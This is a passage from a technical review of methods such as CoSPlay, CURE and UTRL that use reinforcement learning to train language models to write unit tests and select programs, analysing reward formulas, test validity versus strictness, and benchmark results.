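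*CoSPlay* also plots pass counts against true correctness. On all four benchmarks and for both model sizes, programs and tests with more passes were more often correct. The paper calls the correlation strong but gives no coefficient. The plots also combine many problems, and easier problems tend to produce both more passes and more correct programs. Selection requires ranking the programs for a single problem, and a correlation could appear in the combined plots even if pass counts did that poorly.

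The derivation also treats the passes as independent evidence. Twelve programs with the same bug provide much less evidence than twelve separate judgments, and the repair steps make the programs and tests even more dependent on each other. Liang and colleagues warn more generally that feedback from running code can make a test less independent of that code.

### Spurious coupling

*CoSPlay* uses the term spurious coupling for a wrong program and an unreliable test that support each other. Program C and Test 4 from the second-largest-value task are an example, since both leave out the "distinct" requirement and give 5 as the output for [5, 5, 3].

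*CoSPlay* gives a real example from a competition problem with two lists of numbers, A and B. The task is to decide whether a limited number of swaps within A can make every number in A no larger than the number at the same position in B. In one generated test, A was 1, 2, 3, 4 and 999,999,999, and B was 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correct answer is "No" because the largest number in A exceeds everything in B. The test expected "Yes", so a faulty program that printed "Yes" passed. After Step 2, the test expected "No" for the same input, and the faulty program failed.

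Breaking the agreement between a faulty program and a faulty test doesn't always produce a valid test. In another case, the task was to find the largest number of rectangles that overlap at any point. The program and the test both gave 3 when the correct answer was 4. The faulty program failed the replacement test, but that test's expected output was also wrong, so a correct program would have failed it too.

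Step 2 works best when the shared mistake is rare. Suppose 12 of the 16 programs overlook "distinct" and four are correct. Then 12 programs pass the wrong test, which expects 5, and only four pass the valid test, which expects 3. If these are the only tests that separate the programs, Step 2 replaces the valid one. Step 3 then asks the model to change the four correct programs so that they return 5. *CoSPlay* presents low support only as a practical sign of coupling, and notes that a weak model on a hard benchmark may produce too many wrong tests for the method to work.

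### Results and removal experiments

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *CoSPlay* raised average best-of-16 accuracy on four benchmarks from 22.1% to 32.6%. Grouping the top-scoring programs by their outputs on random inputs, and choosing from the group with the most agreement, raised it further to 33.2%. CURE's model of the same size, which was trained on 4,500 problems with ground-truth tests, scored 32.9%. Applying CoSPlay to the CURE model raised its score to 38.6%, so the two methods are partly complementary.

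CoSPlay needs no ground-truth tests, but its competition problems often include sample inputs and outputs, which can help the model interpret the task. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it generated about 682,000 tokens per problem, 28 times as many as ordinary best-of-16. More sampling alone doesn't explain the gain, since ordinary best-of-256 used about 745,000 tokens and scored 22.5% on the same problems, compared with CoSPlay's 37.2%.

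The removal experiments used three samples of 200 problems. The selection score in the table is the best-of-N accuracy when the tests choose among programs written by the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This score is useful for comparing the tests because the same model writes the programs in every row. All figures are percentages and were measured without the final grouping by outputs.

| Version | Valid tests | Correct programs | Selection score | Best-of-16 |
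|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 12.5 | 22.7 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| CoSPlay without the four-step cycle | 55.7 | 19.9 | 34.0 | 33.0 |
| CoSPlay without Step 2 | 74.2 | 26.7 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| CoSPlay without Step 3 | 73.9 | 25.1 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Keeping tests that no program passes | 38.9 | 26.9 | 33.5 | 32.3 |
| Keeping tests that every program passes | 83.9 | 26.6 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Full CoSPlay | 78.7 | 26.5 | 36.5 | 36.7 |

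Most of the improvement over direct sampling came from planning the tests and checking that their predicted outputs agreed, which both happen before the four-step cycle. The cycle added 3.7 points to best-of-16 accuracy.

Keeping the tests that no program passed halved the share of valid tests, so most of those no program passed were probably wrong. The averages don't show how many were valid and exposed a common bug.

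When the tests that every program passed were kept, more tests were valid, but best-of-16 accuracy fell by 2.4 points, a modest drop equal to about 14 of 600 attempted problems. The selection score barely changed. This is the effect expected from trivial tests, which don't change the ranking but take up places that more useful tests could fill.

### More valid tests, but not always better ones

The same pattern appears when *CoSPlay* uses other models. The figures below again come from the 200-problem samples and exclude the final grouping.

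| Model | Valid tests, before → after | Selection score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | 22.1% → 77.4% | 29.7% → 36.2% |
| Absolute-Zero-7B | 23.6% → 84.8% | 29.0% → 29.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 40.8% → 74.0% | 36.0% → 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0% → 79.5% | 40.0% → 38.8% |

Seed-Coder's tests became more valid and better at selecting programs. For Absolute-Zero-7B, the share of valid tests rose by 61 points, but the selection score rose by only half a point. Gemini's tests became much more valid, but their selection score fell slightly. Changes of about a point may be noise, but such large gains in validity should have raised the selection score more if the new tests had also been strict.

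One explanation is that CoSPlay replaced wrong tests that no program passes with valid tests that every program passes. Neither kind affects the ranking, so this replacement would raise validity without improving selection. Step 4 removes tests that every program in the current pool passes, but a test that rejects just one unusual program can remain.

The check on predicted outputs also favours easier tests. *CoSPlay* acknowledges that inputs aimed at likely failures expose bugs better but have outputs that are harder to predict, so the check discards more of them. The random inputs partly make up for this loss, but they are less targeted.

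Results on CodeForces, the hardest of the four benchmarks, suggest that many surviving tests were lenient enough for faulty programs to pass. Only 6.8% of the programs that CoSPlay produced there with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were correct, but 85.0% of the tests were valid, the highest share on any benchmark. If 30% of the problems had at least one correct program, at least 79% of the tests on the other problems would have to be valid. Those other problems would have only faulty programs, and step 4 removes tests that no program passes, so a faulty program must have passed each valid test that survived.

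In *CoSPlay*, selection scores generally rose over the rounds for both Qwen models on all four benchmarks, which is evidence against a collapse into trivial tests. But the score reflects both the validity and the strictness of the tests. Neither CoSPlay nor Sol-Ver reports how many faulty programs the valid tests alone rejected in each round, so neither can show whether those tests became stricter or more trivial.

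### Gains and shared mistakes

Both systems' final programs had to pass trusted benchmark tests, so the gains in code accuracy aren't an artifact of shared mistakes. But the gains don't show that the systems removed shared mistakes, because a method can raise average accuracy by correcting isolated errors while reinforcing an error that most programs share.

CoSPlay's final grouping has this weakness. If nine of sixteen tied programs share a bug and the other seven are correct, the faulty programs form the larger group whenever the random inputs trigger the bug. *CoSPlay*'s proof that the largest group will eventually be the correct one assumes that any particular wrong pattern of outputs becomes less likely as the number of inputs grows. This assumption fails for programs with the same bug, which give matching wrong outputs however many inputs the system adds.

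*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes rewards based on unit tests as "brittle and prone to error propagation". Its system instead uses formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. The system's single-attempt success rate was up to 9.6 times that of baselines that either did no further training or trained without the self-play loop. Formal verification removes the risk that a wrong program passes because a test contains the same error, but it can't detect a specification that misstates the task.

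## CURE: paying for tests that separate correct from incorrect programs

CURE labels each generated program using the task's ground-truth tests. A program counts as correct if it passes all of them and incorrect otherwise. CURE uses these labels, rather than agreement between generated programs and generated tests, to determine the tester's discrimination reward.

Wang and colleagues took CURE's 4,500 training tasks from the easier part of CodeContests, a collection of programming competition problems. They trained the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 350 steps, and Qwen3-4B, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, for 50 steps. They named the resulting models ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, 14B and 4B.

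The tester's prompt calls for a completely accurate test that can distinguish correct code from incorrect code, but its detailed instructions are mostly about accuracy. They tell the model to start with an input it can handle reliably, work out the output step by step, and change the input if it is unsure. Even before training, these instructions steer the tester towards inputs whose outputs are easy to work out.

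CURE's training needs no reference solutions, but it uses ground-truth tests twice, once to reward the coder and once to label the programs that determine the tester's reward. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that training pipelines usually get such tests from human writers or by running reference solutions, and that both are costly. Building CURE's test collection may therefore have required reference solutions.

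### From program selection to a reward

The reward comes from an analysis of best-of-N selection. Wang and colleagues define reward precision as the probability that a correct program passes more generated tests than an incorrect one. Three quantities determine it:

- *p*ᵤ is the probability that a generated test is valid.
- *p*₀₁ is the probability that an incorrect program passes a valid test, so strictness is 1 − *p*₀₁.
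- *p*₀₀ is the probability that an incorrect program passes an invalid test.

The first digit in each subscript refers to the program and the second to the test, with 0 for incorrect and 1 for correct. The analysis assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one.

Now compare one correct program with one incorrect program on a single test. The correct program gains a point on its rival if the test is valid and the incorrect program fails it, which happens with probability *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁). It loses a point if the test is invalid and the incorrect program passes it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀. Otherwise the gap stays the same. The correct program's average gain per test is therefore

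μ = *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁) − (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀.

Wang and colleagues prove that, as the number of tests grows, the probability that the correct program scores higher approaches 1 exactly when μ is above zero. If μ is negative, the probability approaches zero, so extra tests make selection worse. Solving μ > 0 for *p*ᵤ, the share of valid tests, gives the same threshold that *CoSPlay* derives for pass counts.

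When μ is positive and there are *m* tests, the proof also gives a minimum:

P(correct program finishes ahead) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ²*m*/8).

Suppose that 70% of tests are valid and that incorrect programs pass 40% of the valid tests and 10% of the invalid ones. Then μ is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39. With 16 tests, the formula guarantees only a 26% chance that the correct program passes more tests than an incorrect one, but a direct calculation from the same probabilities gives 99.6%. The guarantee is too loose to predict how well selection will work, but it is useful for showing that halving μ quadruples the number of tests required for the same guarantee.

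The result also covers only one pair of programs, whereas best-of-N requires a correct program to beat every incorrect one. This is a small problem in this example, because with 12 incorrect programs, the chance that at least one ties with or beats a given correct program is at most about 5%.

### When code and tests share mistakes

The proof treats the tests as independent draws, and the model writes each one without seeing the others. But if the model tends to misread a task, it can repeat the same mistake across its tests and programs.

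Shared mistakes matter most in individual programs, because *p*₀₁ and *p*₀₀ are averages and can hide them. With the same tester, 70% of whose tests are valid, one incorrect program might misread the task in the way the tester often does. If it passes 90% of the valid tests, since most inputs don't expose the misreading, and half of the invalid ones, its μ is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.08. As the number of tests grows, this one program becomes increasingly likely to outscore the correct programs and mislead best-of-N, even though the average incorrect program falls behind.

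Wang and colleagues assume that invalid tests rarely favour incorrect programs, and acknowledge that this can fail when few tests are valid, when a task is ambiguous, or when the output has only two possible values. The last case is easy to work out. Suppose an incorrect program gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no task on a share *e* of inputs, and its errors are unrelated to the tester's. It then fails a valid test with probability *e*. An invalid test must expect the opposite of the right answer, so the program passes it with probability *e* as well, and

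μ = *e*(2*p*ᵤ − 1).

Selection works on such tasks only if more than half of the tests are valid. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model's tests averaged below 50% validity on four of the five benchmarks in the CURE evaluation, though those averages include other kinds of tasks. If the program and the tester shared errors, an even larger share of the tests would have to be valid.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well models find faults in their own code. They had five models write ten programs for each task in three benchmarks. From the programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, they discarded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the hardest remaining fault for each task. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently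 of it. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

CURE's tester never sees the code, so the 25% figure is the closer comparison, but it still means that three quarters of the faults went undetected. The model may have missed some because it misunderstood the task in the same way twice, and others because they were hard to find. The experiment was deliberately weighted towards hard bugs, so its figures can't separate the two causes.

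The connection between code errors and test errors may also change during training. Fan and colleagues' ZeroCoder trains one model as both coder and tester without ground-truth tests, and uses fixed rules to infer which programs are probably correct. One rule assumes that incorrect programs rarely pass incorrect tests. Fan and colleagues found that fixed rules can become poorly calibrated as the coder and tester change, which they call selector drift. This drift doesn't affect CURE's training rewards, because the labels come from ground-truth tests. CURE's best-of-N selection after training has no such labels, so it still depends on incorrect programs rarely passing incorrect tests.

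### The reward for a single test

μ describes the tester's average behaviour, but GRPO needs a separate reward for each test. Wang and colleagues estimate one from the test's column in the execution matrix. Let *W* be the number of incorrect programs in the sample and *F* the number of those that pass the test. Let *V* be 1 if every correct program passes the test and 0 otherwise. Using *V* as the estimate of *p*ᵤ, and *F*/*W* as the estimate of both *p*₀₁ and *p*₀₀, gives

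μ ≈ *V*(1 − *F*/*W*) − (1 − *V*)*F*/*W* = *V* − *F*/*W*.

*W* is the same for every test of a task, so multiplying by it doesn't change which tests score higher. The result is CURE's tester reward, which appears in the paper as Equation 4 in a longer form:

*R* = *VW* − *F*.

A test earns one point for each incorrect program it rejects if all the correct programs pass it. If any correct program fails, the test loses one point for each incorrect program it accepts.

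The table shows the formula's results for the five tests from the second-largest-value task, where programs A and B are correct and C and D are incorrect. The last column shows the results when the formula is read literally as printed.

| Test | *V* | *F* | Reward | GRPO advantage | Reward under the literal notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: valid, strict | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1.36 | 0 |
| 2: valid, trivial | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.15 | −2 |
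| 3: wrong, matches no program | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 4: wrong, matches the bug | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1.66 | −2 |
| 5: valid, less strict | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.60 | −1 |

This version penalises the misleading Test 4 but gives the trivial Test 2 and the impossible Test 3 the same reward. That makes sense for selection, because neither test affects the ranking. But it also means that a test isn't rewarded just for being valid. A correct expected output raises the reward only if the test also rejects an incorrect program, or if a wrong expected output would have matched an incorrect program's output.

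The penalty for misleading tests also weakens the pressure against trivial ones. Test 2 had an advantage of −0.75 under the basic discrimination reward, but only −0.15 with the penalty, because Test 4 lowers the group's average. With more misleading tests in the group, a trivial test can even get a positive advantage. If the tester writes Test 2, Test 3 and three tests like Test 4, the rewards are 0, 0, −2, −2 and −2. The trivial and impossible tests each get an advantage of +1.22, so the update makes them more likely. This effect should fade as the tester writes fewer misleading tests and more strict ones.

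### Batches with only correct or only incorrect programs

Like the basic discrimination reward, Equation 4 gives the tester nothing to learn from when all 16 programs are correct. Fan and colleagues address this by making faulty copies of a program that their system presumes to be correct and giving extra reward to tests that catch the copies. A strict test can then receive more reward than a trivial one even if the coder made no mistakes.

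If none of the programs is correct, the data can't determine *V*. Setting it to 1 gives a reward of 16 − *F*, and setting it to 0 gives −*F*. These rewards differ by a constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average, so the choice doesn't affect training. CURE's reward then ranks tests in the same order as a zero-sum reward without a validity check, with impossible tests at the top. There is no mention in the paper of leaving these tasks out of the tester's update.

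The evaluation results limit how common batches with no correct program could have been at the start of training. On 200 held-out CodeContests tasks, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model wrote a correct program in 25.6% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard, about 1% of batches would have contained no correct program, and uneven difficulty could only raise that share. Best-of-16 found a correct program for 33.4% of the tasks, so the share was at most about two thirds. The paper doesn't report the actual share during training.

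The coder can still learn from these batches because it gets partial credit. A program that passes six of ten ground-truth tests gets a higher reward than one that passes two, although both count as incorrect in the tester's reward.

Equation 4 also appears to contain a notation error. The paper writes *V* as a product over all the sampled programs, with each factor equal to 1 only if the program is correct and passes the test, so a single incorrect program makes the product zero. Taken literally, the reward would never be positive, and the impossible Test 3 would tie with the strict Test 1 for the highest reward. According to the paper's explanation of the formula, however, only the correct programs need to pass. Training probably followed that explanation, because the share of valid tests rose sharply, and the literal reward would give the tester no reason to prefer a strict valid test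 over an impossible one.

### Comparison with a reward for validity alone

Wang and colleagues compared the full reward with a simpler one, which gives a test 1 if every correct program passes it and 0 otherwise. On the five example tests, the simpler reward is the same for Tests 1, 2 and 5. A tester can get this reward more reliably by choosing inputs whose correct outputs are easy to work out, even though the reward doesn't directly favour trivial tests over strict ones.

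Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was trained for 100 steps under each reward. With the simpler reward, incorrect programs passed 42.2% of valid tests and 14.7% of invalid ones. With the full reward, they passed 36.5% of valid tests and 9.1% of invalid ones. Strictness, the share of valid tests that incorrect programs fail, was therefore 57.8% under the simpler reward and 63.5% under the full one.

If 70% of tests were valid in both runs, μ would be 0.42 under the full reward and 0.36 under the simpler one. Selection would then need about a third more tests under the simpler reward for the same guarantee. Most of the difference in μ comes from strictness, and the rest from invalid tests matching fewer incorrect programs.

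This is the paper's most direct evidence that rewarding discrimination produces stricter tests than rewarding validity, but the difference is modest. Even with the simpler reward, valid tests rejected more than half of the incorrect programs, so the tester didn't collapse into writing trivial tests within 100 steps, though it might have in a longer run. The paper also doesn't specify whether the two testers were measured against the same incorrect programs. If each was measured against programs from its own run, differences between the coders could account for part of the result.

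The paper gives no strictness figure for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether the full reward made tests stricter than they were before training or only slowed a decline in strictness that was faster under the simpler reward.

If the same model wrote the programs and the tests, the 9.1% figure already includes cases in which both contain the same error, so such cases are uncommon on average. They could still be concentrated in a few tasks that the model regularly misreads, and selection would be worse on those tasks.

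Wang and colleagues also tried training only the coder, and replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the samples that earned positive rewards. Full CURE outperformed both. Training only the coder didn't make its tests more accurate, so the improvement in the tester isn't a by-product of learning to program. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did worse because it ignores the information in negative examples.

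### More accurate tests and better selection

CURE raised the share of valid tests by 37.8 percentage points, the share of correct programs by 5.3 points, and best-of-16 accuracy by 9.0 points, on average across five benchmarks and the two Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the 14-billion-parameter model's results before and after training, in percentages. LiveBench is designed to exclude problems in models' training data.

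| Benchmark | Valid tests | Correct programs | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8 → 73.3 | 36.4 → 47.5 | 51.7 → 60.2 |
| MBPP | 72.8 → 91.6 | 76.3 → 78.5 | 83.2 → 88.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7 → 81.4 | 33.5 → 40.5 | 45.1 → 50.5 |
| CodeContests | 43.8 → 86.0 | 25.6 → 32.1 | 33.4 → 44.4 |
| CodeForces | 20.7 → 82.3 | 7.3 → 12.1 | 12.5 → 25.9 |

The gains in test validity are far too large to be noise. Better formatting doesn't explain them either, because only 1% of the larger model's tests and 9% of the smaller model's were in a format the system couldn't read before training. The best-of-16 scores are less certain because each comes from a single run, while the other two measures are averages over 16 runs.

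Best-of-16 accuracy rose partly because the programs improved. Subtracting the share of correct programs from that accuracy gives a rough measure of the gain from selection. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average gain rose from 9.4 to 11.7 points, while the share of valid tests rose from 40% to 83%. Its gain fell from 15.3 to 12.7 points on LiveBench, however, and slightly on LiveCodeBench. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain rose from 6.3 to 11.3 points, and the gain increased on every benchmark. The gain also depends on how many tasks have both correct and incorrect programs to choose from, so a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean weaker tests.

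The tests are easier to judge when the coder stays the same. Wang and colleagues used ReasonFlux-Coder-4B to write tests for programs from two OpenAI models. With GPT-4o-mini as the coder, best-of-16 accuracy averaged 48.3% with its own tests and 53.8% with the ReasonFlux tests. With GPT-4.1-mini, the same switch raised accuracy from 64.4% to 66.2%. They also report that the trained tester outperformed the original Qwen3-4B in this role. So training made the tests more useful for selecting programs, though these results don't show how much of the gain came from more valid tests and how much from stricter ones.

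The smaller gain with GPT-4.1-mini could reflect a problem described in *ACE*, which proposes training a coder against an adversary that searches for its failures. As coders become stronger, generated tests increasingly confirm that programs are correct instead of exposing the remaining failures. But GPT-4.1-mini's own tests were also harder to improve on, since they had already raised its accuracy by 5.2 points over a single attempt, compared with 4.0 points for GPT-4o-mini.

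For the 4-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues changed the tester's reward to shorten its reasoning. Among tests with above-average rewards, the new reward depends only on length and is negative for those longer than the median. If three such tests take 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, they score +1,000, 0 and −3,000 before rescaling, and every below-average test also scores −3,000. The longest of the three therefore scores the same as a misleading test, however many incorrect programs it catches. The average length fell to 64.8% of the original. The tester may have achieved some of that reduction by choosing inputs whose outputs take less work to calculate, which would make the tests easier, but the paper doesn't report strictness for this model.

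### Strictness during training

The paper plots test accuracy, code accuracy and estimated reward over training, and Wang and colleagues describe the three as improving together. None of the curves shows strictness. Test accuracy measures only validity, so it would rise if the tester switched to easier inputs. Code accuracy depends on the coder, which learns from ground-truth tests whether or not the generated tests are strict.

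The estimated reward takes strictness into account, but it can rise while strictness falls. Suppose that at first 40% of tests are valid, and incorrect programs pass 30% of the valid tests and 20% of the invalid ones, so μ is 0.16. Later, 80% of tests are valid, and incorrect programs pass 50% of the valid tests and 10% of the invalid ones. μ has risen to 0.38, although strictness has dropped from 70% to 50%.

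As in UTRL, a better coder leaves less reward for the tester, so the tester's reward curve could stay flat even if the tester is improving. A reward that stays above zero rules out a complete collapse into trivial tests, which earn zero, but not a gradual shift towards easier tests.

Some other results are consistent with such a shift. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model's tests were valid more often on CodeForces (82.3%) than on LiveBench (73.3%), although its programs were correct far less often on CodeForces (12.1%, against 47.5%). Before training, its tests had been less accurate on CodeForces. One explanation is that the tester learned to follow its prompt's instruction to choose inputs it could work through, even when it couldn't solve the task in general.

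The way Wang and colleagues checked the tests may also have contributed. This check requires correct programs, so the evaluation uses reference solutions even though training doesn't. For CodeForces, they took these solutions from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, which had three attempts to write a program that passed all the ground-truth tests. They don't explain how they treated tasks that QwQ-32B failed to solve. If they left those tasks out, the validity figure would cover mainly the easier ones.

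The paper prints four tests written by ReasonFlux-Coder-14B. All four are valid, but each would accept a simple incorrect program:

- One task lists the battery levels of several devices and asks how many a tester can check in order, if checking a charged device drains every later one by a unit. The generated test uses levels of 1, 0, 2, 0 and 3 and expects 3. A program that ignores the draining rule and counts the charged devices also returns 3. The example in the task description would have caught it.
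- Another task asks for the total number of times that the most frequent values appear in a list. The generated test contains one 1, two 2s, three 3s and four 4s, and expects 4. A program that returns the largest number in the list would pass, as would one that counts the distinct values.
- The other two tests are for a task that splits a list into three consecutive parts and minimises the sum of their first elements. The first element of the whole list must always be part of the sum. Both tests accept a program that ignores this rule and adds up the three smallest numbers.

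These four examples show that the trained tester still writes tests that miss obvious mistakes, even though its reward favours strictness. No single test has to catch every bug, and the examples can't show whether the tests became easier with training, because the paper prints no tests from the untrained model.

### Training a coder on the generated tests

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps with rewards based on tests from ReasonFlux-Coder-4B instead of ground-truth tests. Code accuracy, test accuracy and best-of-16 accuracy improved about as much as they did with ground-truth tests.

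The CURE paper calls this label-free reinforcement learning, but the tester had already learned from ground-truth tests. The tester also stayed fixed in this experiment, so unlike a tester co-trained without trusted tests, it couldn't drift towards tests that the new coder could easily pass.

The tester, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, was also a much better programmer than the larger model it was helping to train. On CodeContests, it wrote correct programs 54.6% of the time, compared with 25.6% for the larger model before training. Even before CURE, 52% of Qwen3-4B's tests were valid on average, rising to 79% afterward. The paper doesn't report using the original Qwen3-4B to provide rewards, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from CURE and how much from having a stronger model write the tests.

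Wang and colleagues suggest removing labels from the whole loop as a next step, which Fan and colleagues attempt with ZeroCoder. Without labels, they raised the code accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct by up to 14.5% relative to its starting level. Using as few as ten labelled tasks to correct for selector drift increased the relative gain to as much as 21.6%, close to the results of training with full ground-truth supervision.

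## UTRL: a discrimination reward with two separate models

CURE infers a test's validity from labelled programs, while UTRL checks each generated test against a trusted program and counts any program that fails a valid test as faulty. UTRL therefore gives no reward for failures caused by a test that no correct program could pass, even when every sampled program is wrong. It can also reward a test for catching a bug that an existing set of tests would miss.

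The reference solution causes a different problem on tasks with several acceptable outputs. A test that requires the reference's output counts as valid, so the tester earns reward for rejecting correct programs that answer differently, and the coder loses reward for writing them. Liang and colleagues distinguish evidence that a test agrees with a reference program from evidence that it detects a broken requirement. They suggest also running tests on alternative correct programs, a check the UTRL paper does not report.

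### Alternating training

Lee and colleagues start with two copies of Qwen3-4B, one as the tester and one as the coder. Their main run had three phases:

1. The tester trained for 50 steps while the coder stayed fixed.
2. The coder trained for 330 steps while the tester stayed fixed.
3. The tester trained for another 170 steps against the updated coder, which again stayed fixed.

The training data were 15,249 pairs of a task and a Python solution from TACO, a collection of competition problems. When the tester trains, the fixed coder writes eight programs for each task. The tester receives only the task and writes 12 tests in one answer, reasoning about each test's input and output before writing it.

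Because the coder and tester have separate weights, updating the tester can't change the coder's programs, whereas it can in CURE's single model. Fixing the coder while the tester trains also makes the tester's reward easier to interpret. All the programs in that phase come from the same coder, so a rising reward means that the tester's suites catch more of that coder's faults.

### The tester's reward

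The reward applies to a whole suite and has two parts. The discrimination part is the share of sampled programs that fail at least one valid test:

*R*_disc = programs caught by a valid test / programs sampled.

To find the valid tests, the system runs the reference solution on each input and discards the tests it fails. The validity part is

*R*_valid = valid tests / max(tests in the suite, 12),

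and the full reward is

*r* = 0.85 *R*_disc + 0.15 *R*_valid.

The printed formula for the discrimination part of the reward appears to contain an error. Read literally, it counts programs that pass at least one valid test, which would give trivial test suites the highest reward. The paper's prose and worked diagram both count programs that fail, and the measured results fit that version.

Suppose the tester puts all five tests from the second-largest-value task into one suite. The reference solution fails Tests 3 and 4, leaving Tests 1, 2 and 5. Programs C and D each fail at least one of these, so the discrimination part is 2/4. The validity part is 3/12, and the reward is about 0.46. Removing Test 1 would lower the reward to about 0.24, because the suite would miss program C. Removing Test 5 would lower it only to 0.45, because Test 1 already catches program D, so Test 5 adds no more than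 the trivial Test 2. Scoring the suite as a whole encourages the tester to write tests that catch different bugs, whereas CURE scores each test separately and can reward the same strict test many times.

The weights strongly favour catching programs. With eight programs and 12 tests, catching one more program adds 0.106 to the reward, while one more valid test adds 0.0125. The tester can therefore lose up to eight valid tests to catch one more program and still increase its reward. Wrong tests lower the reward only slightly in training because the reference solution removes them, but they remain in the suite when the tester is used without a reference solution.

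GRPO can reverse this emphasis on some tasks. If every suite in a group catches the same number of programs, their rewards differ only because of validity, and GRPO cancels validity's small weight of 0.15 when it divides by the spread of rewards. On such tasks, the tester learns only to predict outputs correctly, which is easier with simple inputs.

### Why an adversarial system can use a discrimination reward

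The coder's reward is the fraction of valid generated tests that its program passes. The reference solution is used to filter out invalid tests. Neither model's reward uses ground-truth tests.

The two models compete because the tester is rewarded for exposing faulty programs and the coder is rewarded for passing the tests. But the tester earns no reward when a program fails a wrong test. So if each input has only one correct output and the reference solution is right, the tester can't earn reward from a correct program.

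The rewards also aren't strictly zero-sum. A program that passes 11 of 12 valid tests earns the coder 0.92, yet it counts as fully caught in the tester's reward.

Once the coder writes only correct programs, the discrimination part falls to zero, as in the basic design. The validity part would still reward the tester for predicting outputs correctly, so its tests could become trivial but should stay valid. UTRL's training ended far from that point, since the trained coder solved fewer than one in six evaluation tasks.

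### Measured test quality

The main evaluation used 945 TACO tasks, with an average of 202 ground-truth tests each. The first measure, best-of-32 selection, uses each tester's suite to select one of 32 programs per task, then checks that program against the ground-truth tests. The second, fidelity, is the Spearman correlation between two rankings of 128 programs for a task, one based on the generated suite and one on the ground-truth tests. A value of 1 means that the rankings agree perfectly.

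| Tests written by | Correct choices, Qwen3-8B programs | Correct choices, Qwen3-14B programs | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 8.0% | 10.7% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% | 13.4% | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on ground-truth tests | 11.7% | 14.0% | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9% | 17.3% | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 9.8% | 11.6% | 0.641 |
| Qwen3-14B, UTRL | 15.0% | 17.7% | 0.827 |
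| GPT-4o | 10.9% | 11.5% | 0.726 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 15.1% | 0.800 |
| Ground-truth tests | 20.3% | 24.2% | – |

The 4-billion-parameter UTRL tester was better than GPT-4.1 at choosing programs from both sets, by about 15 and 21 tasks out of 945, and roughly matched it on fidelity. It achieved about half of the improvement that ground-truth tests would give. On 511 LiveCodeBench problems, it led GPT-4.1 by a smaller margin of 1.0 to 1.6 points.

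The comparison with supervised fine-tuning favours UTRL for a reason unrelated to its reward. The fine-tuned model learned to list 12 ground-truth tests without reasoning, while UTRL's tester reasons before each test. Lee and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a second model on tests and reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping only the valid tests. This model had higher fidelity (0.648, still well below UTRL's) but was worse at choosing programs than the model trained on ground-truth tests. They suggest that Gemini's tests were less discriminating. If so, best-of-N accuracy depends more on strict tests than fidelity does, because moderately easy tests can rank bad programs correctly but fail to separate the few best ones.

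In another comparison, Lee and colleagues had the untrained model write eight suites per task, kept the one with the highest discrimination reward, and fine-tuned the model on the selected suites. The resulting tester chose correctly for only 9.9% of tasks with Qwen3-8B programs, almost the same as before training. The discrimination reward was much more useful for reinforcement learning than for picking examples to imitate.

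### Changing the weights

Lee and colleagues trained three testers for 50 steps with different weights on the discrimination part. The coder stayed in its original state throughout.

| Weight on discrimination | Valid tests | Correct choices, Qwen3-4B programs | Correct choices, Qwen3-8B programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (validity only) | 64.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.85 | 57.2% | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| 1 (no validity part) | 49.7% | 12.3% | 11.5% |

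In the run with weight 1, which removed the validity part of the reward, just over half of the tests were invalid. Selection also got worse, even though the reference solution still stopped invalid tests from earning discrimination reward. A caption in the paper attributes the mostly invalid tests to the run with weight 0, which contradicts the paper's measurements.

Adding the discrimination part to a validity-only reward lowered validity by 7 points but improved selection by 0.7 to 1.3 points. With more wrong tests in each suite, selection should have worsened unless the valid tests had become stricter or the wrong ones less misleading. The improvement is therefore indirect evidence that the valid tests became stricter, but it amounts to only about 7 to 12 tasks and comes from single runs.

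Most of the improvement over the first 50 steps came from the validity reward, which checks tests against a reference solution. With Qwen3-8B programs, the untrained tester chose correctly 9.8% of the time. Training with the validity reward alone raised this by 3.3 points, and training with the full reward, which adds discrimination, raised it by 4.0. A longer comparison might show a larger difference, since rewarding only validity does little to keep testers choosing difficult inputs.

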